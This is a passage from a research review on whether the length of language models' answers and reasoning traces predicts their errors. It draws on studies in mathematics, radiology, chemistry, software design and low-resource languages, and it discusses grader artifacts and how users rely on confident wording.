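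*U-Space* supports the same conclusion. Counting the distinct uncertainty words in each trace gave AUROCs of 0.559 to 0.634, below those for length in all three models. Among responses of similar length, the scores fell to between 0.521 and 0.586. The counts still carried some information, mostly in Magistral. Only 4% of Gemma 4's traces on TriviaQA contained any of these words.

These findings don't establish why traces grow. If each "maybe" opens another line of reasoning, hedging makes the trace longer, and correcting for length also removes that effect. The cause matters less for spotting errors, because a hedge count that adds almost no information beyond length is redundant whatever makes the trace grow.

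### How the answer format may reconcile the two studies

Althoubi attributes the disagreement to answer format. Length had an AUROC of 0.757 to 0.965 on three sets of open-ended mathematics problems, but only 0.521 to 0.798 on two multiple-choice tests. Most of Devic and colleagues' datasets were multiple choice, and their average scores for reasoning models fall within that lower range.

One reason for the lower scores is guessing. Some right answers to multiple-choice questions are lucky guesses, and nothing in the model's output can distinguish a lucky guess from an unlucky one. Suppose a model has accuracy $a$, a random guess is right with probability $c$, and the model either knows the answer or guesses at random. The share of questions it knows is

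$$K = \frac{a - c}{1 - c}$$

At best, a signal ranks every known answer above every wrong one and does no better than chance on the lucky guesses. Its highest possible AUROC is therefore

$$\frac{K}{a} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{(1-K)\,c}{a}$$

Gemma-3-12B got 38.6% of the usable answers right on GPQA-Diamond, a science test with four options per question. By this formula, it got 18.1% right without luck, so more than half of its right answers were lucky. No signal from its output could have scored above 0.735.

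Guessing can't be the whole explanation. On MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question, the ceiling was at least 0.98 for every model, yet the score for length never exceeded 0.798. Althoubi suggests that length varies less on multiple-choice questions. Average lengths provide little evidence for this, since Qwen3-8B with reasoning on wrote 4,896 tokens per question on MMLU-Pro and 5,251 on MATH-500. However, the spread around those averages matters more, and it could still differ between the two benchmarks.

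Format and subject are also hard to separate here, because all three open-ended sets were mathematics. Devic and colleagues' results help slightly. OpenThinker2's highest score was on TriviaQA, which is open-ended but not mathematical. But its score on NonambigQA, the other short-answer set, was 0.746, lower than on four of the multiple-choice sets. A cleaner test would ask a model the same questions with and without the answer options.

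Both findings can be true. A model without reasoning training still has to write out the steps of a mathematics problem, and harder problems have more steps. When it only has to pick one of four diagnoses, it may write a similar explanation whether or not it knows the answer. In that case, length would become informative only after training made the model write more on questions it finds difficult.

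Althoubi found that the AUROC of length falls by 0.079 to 0.220 on benchmarks other than MATH-500. Much of this fall may be due to format, because nearly three quarters of the problems in those benchmarks were multiple choice. Unfamiliar material alone doesn't seem to be the cause, because length had its highest AUROC in the study, 0.965, on AMC, one of the other mathematics sets.

### When the grader creates the link

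Word-matching graders tend to reject correct answers that are long, so they can create an apparent link between length and error when there is none. Suppose a model gives 100 short answers and 100 long ones, and 80 of each are correct. Length then doesn't predict errors, and its AUROC is 0.5. If the grader wrongly rejects half of the correct long answers, it will record 20 errors among the short answers and 60 among the long ones. The AUROC of length will rise to about 0.71, although the model's reliability hasn't changed.

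Santilli and colleagues warn that this can also make more sophisticated measures look better than they are. For example, one common measure of confidence multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer. Each probability is below 1, so the product shrinks as the answer grows, and a long answer looks uncertain even if the model was fairly sure of every word. If the grader also penalises length, the measure appears to detect the model's mistakes when some of those mistakes are the grader's.

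This problem is less likely to affect the main trace studies. Althoubi's grader checked only whether the final number or option letter matched, so extra words in the working could not lower the score. Devic and colleagues used a language model as the judge. Santilli and colleagues recommend this approach, but they advise checking the judge against human ratings first.

Gemma-3-12B gave a calculated value instead of an option letter in about 7% of its responses on GPQA-Diamond. The grader used exact matching, so it marked these responses wrong. They also tended to be longer than average, which would make length look more informative on the multiple-choice tests than it was. The token limit had a similar effect on AIME, where it cut off 8% to 11% of the reasoning models' responses, compared with under 1% on MATH-500.

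### Length or abandoned attempts

When a long trace ends in a wrong answer, the length itself might have caused the error, or the trace might be long because it contains failed attempts. Feng and colleagues tried to separate these explanations. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet turn each trace into a diagram of its steps and mark as "failed" those in abandoned lines of reasoning, then measured the share of failed steps. A 20-step trace with 10 failed steps would score 0.5, as would a 100-step trace with 50. "Failed" means only that the step was abandoned, so a trace can reach a wrong answer and still score 0.

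Among attempts at the same question, those with a smaller share of failed steps were more likely to be correct. This held for all ten models, in both mathematics and science. Length was a less consistent predictor. Feng and colleagues then sampled 64 traces per question and picked one by each measure. On AIME 2025, picking the trace with the smallest share of failed steps raised accuracy by roughly 5 to 13 percentage points over a random pick. Picking the shortest trace also helped most models, but not GPT-oss 120B. They describe this as causal evidence, which seems too strong, because choosing among finished traces shows that a measure predicts correctness without changing anything in the traces.

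Their editing experiment is better evidence of cause. They took 80 wrong traces from DeepSeek-R1 and 160 from GPT-oss 120B, found the first and last failed branches in each, and cut the trace at the end of the branch. The model then continued eight times from each of three versions: one with the branch left in, one with it deleted, and one with a short summary in its place. The table gives the percentage of continuations that reached the right answer.

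| Model | Branch | Left in | Deleted | Summarised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | First | 20.9 | 29.4 | 28.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Last | 9.7 | 23.8 | 22.6 |
| GPT-oss 120B | First | 28.1 | 36.4 | 29.5 |
| GPT-oss 120B | Last | 16.5 | 27.3 | 25.2 |

Deleting a failed branch raised accuracy by 8 to 14 percentage points. A failed attempt therefore does harm even after the model has abandoned it, probably because its text still influences what comes next. In three of the four cases, summarizing the branch worked nearly as well as deleting it, which suggests that most of the harm came from the full text of the attempt. The exception was the first failed branch in GPT-oss 120B, where the summary recovered little of the lost accuracy.

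Deletion also makes the trace shorter, so this experiment can't fully separate failure from length. A better test would replace each failed branch with harmless text of the same length. *U-Space* reports the closest experiment to this. It filled Gemma 4's reasoning trace with counting ("1, 2, 3" and so on), in some cases up to 20,000, before the model answered one of 24 simple questions, such as the colour of snow. At every length tested, the model would still have given its original answer if it always picked the most likely token. The questions were so easy that errors were unlikely anyway, but the result does show that a long trace does not necessarily make the answer wrong.

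Together, the experiments suggest that failed steps do more damage than length does. This fits what Wang and colleagues found when they trained models to abandon an unpromising attempt and start again. In one example, two models began with the same unsuitable inequality. The model with this training restarted and solved the problem, while the other never recovered. Across several benchmarks, the training led to higher accuracy than a standard method with the same training budget.

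### When the trace is hidden

Someone who sees only the final answer cannot see most of this evidence. A model may abandon five approaches and then give a one-line reply that looks the same as one it reached directly. The length of the visible answer is therefore a poor substitute for the length of the trace. In the radiology test by Farajiamiri and colleagues, for instance, right and wrong answers had nearly the same median length.

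Some products show how long the model spent thinking, and developers can often see how many reasoning tokens it used. An unusually long wait is a mild reason for caution, though a busy server can also cause one. For example, suppose that a model is right 80% of the time, that trace length has an AUROC of 0.70, and that the lengths of right and wrong traces follow bell curves of equal width on some scale. About 39% of the longest fifth of traces would lead to wrong answers, compared with 15% of the rest. It would be sensible to check the answers from the longest fifth first, but most of them would be right, and most of the errors would be among the other answers.

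A user also needs experience with the same model on similar questions to know what counts as unusually long, because typical length varies by model and task. In Althoubi's tests, Qwen3-8B with reasoning enabled averaged 4,896 tokens on MMLU-Pro and 16,058 on AIME. The smaller Olmo 3 model averaged 8,111 on MMLU-Pro, while Gemma-3-27B averaged 488.

Asking the same question several times and comparing the answers is more informative than measuring trace length, and it doesn't require access to the trace. For the two Qwen3 models with reasoning on, agreement among eight answers had an AUROC of 0.805 and 0.830 across the four benchmarks other than MATH-500, compared with about 0.74 and 0.75 for length. Agreement can still mislead, especially when there are only a few possible answers. When Qwen3-8B gave two wrong answers to the same GPQA-Diamond question, they matched 77% of the time with reasoning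 on and 65% with it off.

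## Specialist work: chest X-rays, chemistry and software diagrams

In specialist work, users often want a long answer. A report on a chest X-ray has to cover the heart, lungs and bones, and most patients could not check it. If length showed which reports to distrust, a hospital could screen them without knowing the right answers. *HalluCXR*, published in May 2026, makes the most direct case for using length this way.

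### The X-ray test

The researchers gave six models 856 chest X-rays from one institution. For each image, they asked for a description of all visible findings, a yes-or-no answer about one named finding, and a differential diagnosis (a list of conditions that could explain the image). This produced 15,408 outputs. Five of the models write text: GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Flash and three small open models (InternVL2, LLaVA-NeXT and Qwen2-VL). The sixth, BiomedCLIP, only compares the image with a fixed list of findings and reports those that match.

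The correct answers came from radiologists' reports, which software had reduced to 12 kinds of finding, such as a fracture or fluid around the lungs. A program searched each output for these findings, allowing for negations such as "no evidence of". It counted an output as hallucinated if the output named a finding that was absent or omitted one that was present. This is broader than the usual meaning of hallucination, which covers false statements but not omissions. The program's results closely matched 250 labels that two of the researchers assigned by hand (F1 of 0.959). By this measure, the share of outputs with an error ranged from 61.9% for BiomedCLIP to 82.3% for Qwen2-VL.

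### Length as a risk score

Outputs with errors averaged 1,297 characters, compared with 402 for those without. The Spearman correlation between length and error was 0.440, where 0 means no tendency to rise together and 1 means they always do. For detecting errors, length had an AUROC of 0.782 across all six models. It was higher for some individual models, at 0.908 for InternVL2, 0.898 for Gemini 3 Flash and 0.881 for LLaVA-NeXT.

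Other information seemed to add little. A logistic model, which turns inputs into a probability, scored 0.843 with length alone and 0.858 with the language model's stated confidence, the type of question and the number of true findings added. The 0.843 score is puzzling, because a simple logistic model with one input ranks outputs in the same order as the input itself, so it should have scored about 0.782. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

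The error rate fell from 59.1% in the shortest fifth of outputs to 34.6% in the next fifth, then rose with length to 74.7%, 92.9% and 97.3%. The high rate in the shortest fifth comes from BiomedCLIP, whose outputs averaged 128 characters or fewer. Most of them contained errors, and they made up a sixth of all outputs, enough to fill more than four fifths of the shortest group.

### Length or type of question

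Much of the signal comes from the type of question. Gemini 3 Flash made errors in 20.8% of its yes-or-no answers, which averaged 187 characters. For descriptions, the error rate was 95.7% and the average length 1,229 characters, and for diagnoses they were 97.2% and 1,834. One could therefore predict most errors without measuring length, by treating yes-or-no answers as safe and all other answers as risky. The published error rates imply that this rule would do about as well as length:

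| Model | AUROC of length | AUROC of question type alone |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL2 | 0.908 | 0.896 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.898 | 0.910 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 0.881 | 0.849 |

Users already know which type of question they asked, so they learn much less from length than an AUROC of 0.9 suggests. The low error rates on yes-or-no questions are also misleading, because the right answer was "yes" 79% of the time and Gemini 3 Flash and LLaVA-NeXT answered "yes" by default. Always answering "yes" would give an error rate of 21%, almost exactly that of these two models.

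Measured separately for each type of question, length had an AUROC of 0.789 for diagnoses and 0.645 for descriptions. These scores still combine all six models. BiomedCLIP gave about two thirds of the error-free diagnoses, so knowing only whether a diagnosis came from BiomedCLIP would give an AUROC of about 0.77. For descriptions, it would give only about 0.56. The score of 0.645 is therefore better evidence that length itself carries some information, though not much. The paper doesn't report a score for a single model on a single type of question, which a hospital would need.

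### More findings, more chances to be wrong

A longer report usually names more findings, and one false finding is enough to count the whole report as hallucinated. The marking method may strengthen this effect. A differential diagnosis is supposed to list possibilities, but a program that searches for keywords could count a reasonable possibility as a fabrication if the patient didn't have it. This may partly explain why all five text-writing models had error rates above 96% on diagnoses.

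The counts of individual errors don't show that claims in longer outputs are less reliable. Gemini 3 Flash's outputs were nearly ten times as long as BiomedCLIP's on average, but they contained only 3.4 times as many fabrications (6,143 against 1,794). GPT-5.1 wrote about 60% more than Gemini 3 Flash, yet almost the same share of their outputs contained an error (71.1% and 71.2%). To test whether reliability falls with length, the researchers would have needed to count correct claims too, so they could calculate factual precision.

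Omissions follow a different pattern. BiomedCLIP missed 2,836 findings, while Gemini 3 Flash missed 1,061. Across all models, outputs missed 71.2% of pneumothorax cases, in which air leaks into the space around a lung and can make it collapse. A short report that misses a pneumothorax would pass a length check, even though the omission could be dangerous.

### Summaries and answers based on documents

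A mixture of tasks also complicates a result in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026). Agnimo, Korba and colleagues compared 46 measures of uncertainty, using the number of tokens as a baseline. One of their datasets, RAGTruth, contains summaries, answers to questions about a passage, and descriptions written from data. Human annotators marked any text that the source did not support.

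For Llama 2 13B, an open model from 2023, the share of responses with at least one unsupported passage rose from 27% in the shortest fifth to 85% in the longest. Length had an AUROC of 0.75, higher than any of the 46 uncertainty measures for that model and dataset. Within each fifth, however, length did little better than chance, with average AUROCs of 0.54 to 0.57.

The low scores within each fifth are consistent with the overall trend. If the error rate rose evenly with length, from 0.27 in the shortest fifth to 0.85 in the longest, length would score about 0.75 overall but only about 0.56 on average within a fifth. Length can help predict whether a very short or a very long response is more likely to be wrong, but it is little help when two responses are similar in length. Neither figure shows whether the long responses had more errors because of their length or because they came from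 a different task.

Agnimo and colleagues also found that length did not indicate whether long answers to encyclopedia questions were reliable (average AUROC 0.49). They had limited these answers to 256 tokens, and 99.45% of Llama 2 13B's valid answers reached the limit. A firm that caps the length of its model's answers could likewise lose length as a sign of unreliability.

### Chemistry questions with exact answers

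*MolecularIQ* (Bartmann, Schimunek and colleagues, 2026) tested 38 open models on 5,111 questions about molecules written as strings of letters and symbols. For example, a model had to count the rings in a molecule, list the atoms in them, or design a molecule with certain features. Software checked each final answer exactly, so extra claims elsewhere in the response couldn't make it wrong.

For each of the ten best-performing models, wrong responses were significantly longer on average than right ones. Bartmann and colleagues suggest that models write longer reasoning traces when they are struggling. That fits the results from mathematics, but the study compared responses to different questions, so the difficulty of the questions could explain both the length and the errors. Some prompts asked for up to five things at once, and a response counted as correct only if every part was right.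 On more than 1,000 of the questions, none of the 38 models ever gave a correct answer. The study does not report an AUROC for length, so it is unclear how well length would identify individual errors.

Some of the longest responses may have failed because they never reached a usable answer. At low reasoning effort, 93.6% of GPT-OSS 20B's answers to counting questions had the right form, such as a whole number, compared with 76.9% at high effort.

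More reasoning still helped overall. GPT-OSS 120B answered 15.9% of the questions correctly at low reasoning effort, 26.5% at medium and 47.5% at high. Turning the effort down because wrong responses were longer would have made the model much less accurate.

### Software diagrams

The length of a model's reasoning trace had no significant link with errors in a study of software design. In *Tracing Hallucinations in LLM Reasoning for UML Class Diagram Generation*, Rahmanian, Khomh and colleagues (2026) asked the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 to turn written requirements into class diagrams, which show the kinds of object in a program, such as customers and orders, and how they relate. The model attempted 20 exercises three times each, with different amounts of randomness, and the researchers marked errors in all 60 traces by hand.

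The traces ranged from 506 to 9,632 tokens, but the Spearman correlation between their length and the number of errors was only -0.011. The average number of errors, from the shortest quarter of traces to the longest, was 6.20, 7.27, 8.67 and 5.93. The longest traces had the fewest errors on average, even though they had the most room for them. 60 traces are too few to rule out a modest correlation of up to about 0.25 in either direction.

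The type of error may help explain this result. Almost half of the errors (48.2%) were mismatches between the trace and the final diagram. For example, the model might plan to give an account a number and then leave the number out of the diagram. It can make this kind of mistake when writing up its design, however long it spent reasoning. The pattern may not hold for newer models, since these mismatches made up only 5.8% of the errors in 20 traces from DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

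The model made fewer errors on more complex requirements, with a correlation of -0.325 between complexity and errors. The complexity score was a weighted count of sentences and words, so it mostly measured the requirements' length. Rahmanian and colleagues suggest that longer requirements may give the model more explicit information and leave it less to invent, but they didn't test this.

### Why the results differ

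Length tends to be more informative when difficulty varies widely, which probably explains part of the contrast between chemistry and software diagrams. The chemistry questions ranged from simple counts to problems that no model could solve, while the software exercises were all textbook problems with 5 to 11 classes.

The studies also counted errors differently. In the X-ray and document tests, a single mistake made the whole response count as wrong. The software study counted every error separately, including reasoning errors that never reached the diagram. So although all four studies compare length with error, the two on visible answers don't measure the same relationship as the two mainly on reasoning traces.

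### Using length to decide what to check

The best single cut-off in *HalluCXR* was 745 characters. Flagging outputs longer than this caught 68.7% of those with errors and passed 89.3% of those without. About 72% of all outputs contained an error, so about 94% of the flagged outputs would be wrong, as would about 47% of those that passed. The cut-off would pass almost everything from BiomedCLIP, even though that model's error rate was 61.9%, and would flag most descriptions from GPT-5.1, which averaged 2,084 characters, whether or not they were correct.

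A hospital or firm would do better to set a separate threshold for each model and task. It could collect typical cases with known answers, record the length of each response and whether it was right, and choose a threshold that flags as many responses as its staff have time to check. It should then test the threshold on new labelled cases, because a threshold usually performs better on the cases used to choose it. Changing the model or prompt can alter the typical length of responses, so the threshold would need to be tested again after either change.

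The most important figure is the error rate among responses that pass. If 5 of 100 passed responses are wrong, the true rate could plausibly be from about 2% to 11%. A hospital would need many more than 100 cases before it let short reports through without review. For some tasks, no threshold would be useful. About 97% of Gemini 3 Flash's diagnoses contain an error, so staff would need to check all of them.

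## Languages in which models are weak

Language models learn mostly from text in English and a few other widely written languages, so they tend to do worse in low-resource languages, which have little text to train on. The largest study of answer length in these languages found that answers were shorter, and found no link between length and the rate of errors. Answers should be longer where a model's knowledge is weaker if Zhang and colleagues are right that an unsure model starts with a safe, uninformative word and then has to keep writing.

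### Longer answers in stronger languages

For this study, ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?*, put 51,133 questions to 11 open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. The questions were in 30 languages, from Spanish and Chinese to Basque and Sindhi, but not English. GPT-4 wrote them from Wikipedia articles, which then served as the reference for checking the answers. The researchers trained a detector to flag hallucinated tokens, and corrected its counts for its known mistakes:

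$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{P \times H}{R \times N}$$

Here $N$ is the total number of tokens in the answers and $H$ is the number the detector flags as hallucinated. $P$ is the share of flagged tokens that are hallucinated, and $R$ is the share of hallucinated tokens that the detector catches. If it flags 80 tokens out of 1,000, with $P$ at 0.9 and $R$ at 0.75, the estimated rate is 9.6%. Dividing by $N$ means a long answer doesn't get a higher rate just for having more tokens.

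The models wrote longer answers in the languages they handled better. Those answers contained more hallucinated tokens in total, but the hallucination rate, meaning the share of tokens that were hallucinated, was no higher. Across languages, the correlation between answer length and hallucination rate was practically zero (-0.05). The rate was also unrelated to how much text a language has on the web or in Wikipedia. Sindhi, which has only about 18,000 Wikipedia articles, had the lowest rate, at 5.83%, and Hebrew had the highest, at 16.81%.

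The Hebrew figure depends heavily on the correction. The detector caught only 33% of hallucinated tokens in the Hebrew test data, so the formula multiplied the flagged share by about 2.5, compared with about 1.2 for Sindhi. Without the correction, the rates would be roughly 6.7% for Hebrew and 4.9% for Sindhi.

The correction is doubtful because $P$ and $R$ come from text in which GPT-4 had deliberately inserted errors. Ordinary answers probably contain fewer errors, so a larger share of the flags would be false alarms. As a check, ul Islam and colleagues recalculated the rates for five languages using human labels, and the two sets of estimates correlated at 0.83. But both sets are based on the same flagged tokens, so they would tend to agree anyway.

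Noisy estimates can hide a real correlation. Even with perfect measurements, a correlation of -0.05 across 30 languages would be compatible with a true value from about -0.4 to 0.3. However, the larger models' advantage over the smaller ones was greatest when responses were long.

The study also left out Amharic, Aymara, Hausa and Tamil, which are among the languages in which models are weakest, because GPT-4 and Gemini wrote them too poorly to produce usable test data. The correlation compares whole languages, so it can't show whether the longer of two Hindi answers is less reliable.

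### Shorter answers with more padding

Ul Islam and colleagues measured padding only by reading 60 German and Arabic answers, 10% of which repeated words or sentences. *Facts Do Care About Your Language* (Berman, Kansal and Liu, 2025) had people rate padding. The researchers gave two Llama 3.1 models 54 school questions, such as what causes ocean tides, in 12 languages, including Nepali, Māori and Tulu. They translated the answers into English before measuring their length, so that all the lengths they compared were of English text.

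The 70-billion-parameter model gave shorter answers in languages with fewer speakers (the correlation between number of speakers and answer length was 0.42). The 8-billion-parameter model gave shorter answers overall and did not show this pattern. Bilingual raters scored answers in a few of the languages. They counted how many of the expected keywords each answer contained, and rated incorrect information from 1 to 3 and irrelevant content from 1 to 5, with higher ratings being worse.

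| Model | Language | Keywords present | Incorrect information | Irrelevant matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | English | 94.44% | 1.04 | 1.35 |
| 8B | Hindi | 51.17% | 1.50 | 2.13 |
| 8B | Hebrew | 27.28% | 1.93 | 3.48 |
| 70B | English | 97.48% | 1.09 | 1.26 |
| 70B | Farsi | 87.36% | 1.06 | 1.13 |
| 70B | Hindi | 77.25% | 1.13 | 1.30 |
| 70B | Hebrew | 69.25% | 1.44 | 2.11 |

The 8B model had the largest gap in its scores for irrelevant matter, with 3.48 in Hebrew and 1.35 in English, but its answers didn't get shorter in languages with fewer speakers. The 70B model is a better example of answers that are both shorter and more padded. Its answers tended to get shorter in those languages, but it scored 2.11 for irrelevant matter in Hebrew and 1.26 in English.

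In a language where a model is weak, its answers can be shorter yet contain a larger share of padding, because they also lose useful content. Suppose an English answer about tides has 50 words, of which 45 explain the pull of the moon and 5 are padding. A Hebrew answer has 30 words, of which 15 mention the moon and 15 are padding, saying that tides occur on coasts and matter to fishermen. Padding makes up half of the Hebrew answer and a tenth of the English one, but a reader who took length as a warning would distrust the English answer because it is 20 words longer.

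Simple counts of repetition would also have been misleading. In the 70B model, repeated words were more common in languages with more speakers, probably because answers in those languages were longer.

The manual evaluation was small, covering at most 378 answers (54 questions, in three languages for one model and four for the other). Berman and colleagues don't state how many people rated each language, and a strict Hebrew rater could account for some of the difference. The 70B model's answers also had slightly less irrelevant content in Farsi than in English, so padding doesn't increase in every language with less training text.

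### Length and accuracy in newer models

No study from 2026 appears to have measured length, padding and accuracy together in low-resource languages. The closest, *Cross-Lingual Gaps in Visual STEM Reasoning* (Swastik R, 2026), tested eight models on 980 questions about images in English and six Indian languages. Every model was less accurate in every Indian language than in English, but the effect on length varied.

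Aya-Vision-8B behaved as the rambling theory predicts. Its responses averaged 123 characters in English and 310 to 514 in the Indian languages, while its accuracy fell from 42.0% to an average of 20.2%. InternVL2.5-8B answered with single letters in English and full sentences in the Indian languages. But Qwen3-VL-30B lost the most accuracy, 24.9 percentage points, and its responses did not get longer. The responses of GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 4 Maverick did not get longer either.

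The prompt asked for only an option letter or a number, so most of Aya's extra text was unwanted, though some of it may have been useful reasoning. Swastik R doesn't know why Aya wrote more and mentions lower confidence as one possibility.

The marking may also have exaggerated the link between length and error. Software searched each response for a letter or number and marked the response wrong if it found none. This happened to 9.1% of Aya's English responses and 54.3% of its responses in Tamil, Telugu and Kannada. Aya's accuracy fell 13.2 points further in these three languages than in Hindi, Bengali and Marathi, but only 4.5 points further when Swastik R left out the responses in which the software found no letter or number. Translation errors in the questions could also explain some of the lost accuracy. The questions were translated by machine, and a check of 300 translations, done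 with the help of a language model, found major errors in 19%.

*PluraMath* (Hämmerl, Dementieva and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 reasoning models on mathematics in 18 underrepresented languages, from Hindi and Polish to Upper Sorbian, which has about 13,000 native speakers. The models scored lower in these languages than in high-resource ones. Larger models scored higher and needed less reasoning, but this comparison between models doesn't show whether a single model writes more in a language in which it is weak.

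Open-ended advice would be a better test of padding, because the task does not limit the length of the answer. *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (Jain and Chopra, 2026) used a language model to score five models' answers to 20 requests for advice. The scores were consistently lower in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew than in English, but the researchers did not report whether the lower-scoring answers were longer.

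### How the unit of length changes the result

A model can appear to write more in a weaker language if one counts tokens, but less if one counts words. The tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, is usually built from mostly English text, so it can represent many English words as one token each but breaks unfamiliar words from other languages into several. When Hämmerl and colleagues ran the same mathematics problems through one tokenizer, the Hindi, Odia and Amharic versions had notably more tokens than the English ones.

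Which language gets longer answers can depend on whether length is measured in words or tokens. In *Investigating the Influence of Prompt and Response Languages on LLM Content Generation*, Nguyen, Tieu and colleagues (2026) asked five models 68 questions in English and Norwegian. The Norwegian answers were about 20% shorter in words (an average of 345, against 428 for English) but 31% longer in tokens (804 against 614). Word counts aren't neutral either, because Norwegian joins words that English keeps apart, such as *informasjonstetthet* for "information density".

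A token limit can cut off answers in one language more often than in another. Most of the models in this test could write at most 1,000 tokens. Closing punctuation was missing from 58 of the Norwegian answers to Norwegian questions and 13 of the English answers to English questions. Researchers who scored accuracy under such a limit might mark the unfinished Norwegian answers wrong and conclude that long answers in weaker languages are unreliable.

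Answer length also depends on how the user asks. When Nguyen and colleagues asked in English for an answer in Norwegian, the average fell to 204 words. Length varies even among languages that models handle well. In *Cross-Lingual Response Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026), Claude's answers to the same 12 sets of prompts averaged 266 words in French, 213 in English and 205 in German. A French answer that is longer than its English equivalent is therefore not a sign that the model is weak in French.

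Tokenizers can also distort error rates. In *A multilingual hallucination benchmark*, Thoresen and Smart (2026) tested five models on questions about a Wikipedia passage supplied in the prompt. They trained a classifier for each language to flag tokens the passage did not support. The table shows the results for the smallest and largest models.

| Language | Qwen3-0.6B, tokens flagged | Qwen3-0.6B, answers with a flag | Cogito 70B, tokens flagged | Cogito 70B, answers with a flag |
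|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3% | 7% | 2% | 3% |
| German | 9% | 17% | 5% | 6% |
| Danish | 17% | 52% | 7% | 8% |
| Icelandic | 36% | 60% | 15% | 19% |

All five models had their highest rates in Icelandic. This seems to conflict with ul Islam and colleagues' finding that errors are unrelated to how much text a language has, but the two studies tested different skills. Thoresen and Smart measured whether a model sticks to a text it has been given, while ul Islam and colleagues asked questions without supplying the article. Thoresen and Smart also did not correct for the classifiers' mistakes, and they warn that false alarms may be more common in lower-resource languages.

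They suggest that splitting words into more tokens may inflate the share of tokens flagged. This happens only if the flagged words split more than the others, as invented names well might. If every word splits into twice as many tokens, the flagged tokens and the total both double, so the share stays the same. Suppose one word in ten is a false name. If each word is one token, the share is 10%. If the name becomes four tokens and the other words two each, the share is 4 out of 22, or 18%.

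The share of answers with a flag is more vulnerable because each extra token can be falsely flagged. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of tokens, independently of one another, a correct answer has about a 10% chance of a false flag at 10 tokens and 18% at 20 tokens.

Models can't write fluently in their weakest languages, which gives readers a more obvious warning. *Text Generation in Low-Resource Languages Using Human-Curated Vocabularies* (2026) reports that when models were given a plain request to write in Hitu, a small language of eastern Indonesia, 83.6% of the words they produced were not in the language. For languages with a moderate amount of training text, the figure was under 3%. In those languages, a model can write fluently about things it doesn't know, and readers may have to judge its reliability by how certain it sounds.

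### Confident wording in five languages

In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) studied how models use confident phrases and how readers respond to them. They gave GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models 7,494 multiple-choice exam questions in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. The prompt included ten example answers, half with confident phrases, such as "I'm sure it's A", and half with doubtful ones, such as "It might be B". The researchers then calculated how often answers with confident phrases were wrong.

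In the reader test, 45 bilingual speakers for each of French, German and Japanese saw difficult geography questions in both English and the other language. With each question they saw the opening of a model's answer, such as "It is most likely", and chose whether to use that answer or look it up themselves later. Multiplying the two rates gives the chance that a confident answer is wrong and the reader relies on it anyway. For GPT-4o in Japanese, this is 0.7891 × 14.85% = 11.72%.

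| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readers rely on a confident phrase | 66.34% | 54.54% | 61.90% | 78.91% |
| GPT-4o is wrong when confident | 11.26% | 15.97% | 15.42% | 14.85% |
| Combined risk, GPT-4o | 7.47% | 8.71% | 9.55% | 11.72% |
| Llama 8B is wrong when confident | 37.98% | 62.68% | 76.79% | 69.64% |
| Combined risk, Llama 8B | 25.20% | 34.19% | 47.53% | 54.95% |

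When they sounded confident, all three models were wrong more often in the other languages than in English. GPT-4o was slightly more accurate when it used confident phrases, but the Llama models were about equally accurate however certain they sounded. The smaller Llama model got only 23% of the German questions right, which is worse than random guessing among four options, so it may have had trouble with the test format.

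Japanese has the highest combined risk, mainly because readers rely on the model more in that language. GPT-4o hedged more in Japanese, with doubtful phrases in 59% of its answers, as studies of Japanese speech would suggest. But the same people relied on the model more in Japanese than in English, whether the phrase was doubtful, moderate or confident. If hedging is normal in Japanese, readers may treat "I think" as politeness and ignore the doubt.

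The combined risk covers only confident answers, so it doesn't reflect how often a model gives them. GPT-4o used confident phrases in 42% of its English answers and 53% of its German ones. Multiplying the combined risk by these shares gives the percentage of all answers that would be confident, wrong and relied on, which is about 3.1% in English and 5.1% in German. In Japanese, at most 41% of answers were confident, so the percentage is at most 4.8%. By this measure, German is riskier than Japanese, but the calculation leaves out the added risk from Japanese readers' trust in hedged answers.

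The product is also only an estimate, because it combines error rates from exam questions with reliance rates from geography questions. Readers never saw a complete answer, so they couldn't notice when one looked wrong. GPT-4o was instructed to include a phrase about its certainty but often left it out. It included one in 29% of English responses and 89% of French ones, and the researchers dropped the rest, so the rates for different languages cover different sets of questions.

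Models rarely add such phrases unless prompted to, and readers relied on plain answers even more than on explicitly confident ones.

### Confidence in weaker languages

All five of these languages have plenty of training text. For languages in which models are weaker, the evidence concerns numerical confidence, which researchers can calculate from a model but users normally don't see. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026) compared 25 models' results in English with those in 13 other languages. Outside English, accuracy fell by an average of 3.5 percentage points, but confidence fell by only 1.8. The mismatch was largest in Swahili, followed by Thai and Tamil.

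These averages are small, but they matter if a firm uses confidence to decide which answers to accept without review. The researchers chose a confidence threshold for each model at which 95% of the accepted English answers were right. When they applied the same thresholds to Tamil, 90% were right, so the error rate among accepted answers doubled. The firm would need to test its threshold in each language.

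Later training may contribute to the problem. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) found that training models to follow instructions made them overconfident in low-resource languages, even though the training included no text in those languages and didn't improve the models' performance in them.

Hallucination detectors seem to be less affected by low-resource languages than the models are. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) reports that models' accuracy dropped consistently in these languages, while the detectors' performance stayed fairly stable. The most stable detectors used the model's internal activity, which a chatbot's readers can't see. Detectors that used only the answer's text were less dependable.

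## Confident wrong answers that are short

An answer can be short, specific and false. One question in AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu (British thermal units) per short ton. The right answer is 24.8. The reply "28.0 million Btu per short ton" is wrong, but it gives a precise figure in the expected unit without padding or hedging, so a user who distrusts only long answers would accept it. The longest of the sample replies published with the question is the one in which the model says it can't be certain without checking a source.

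### How AA-Omniscience works

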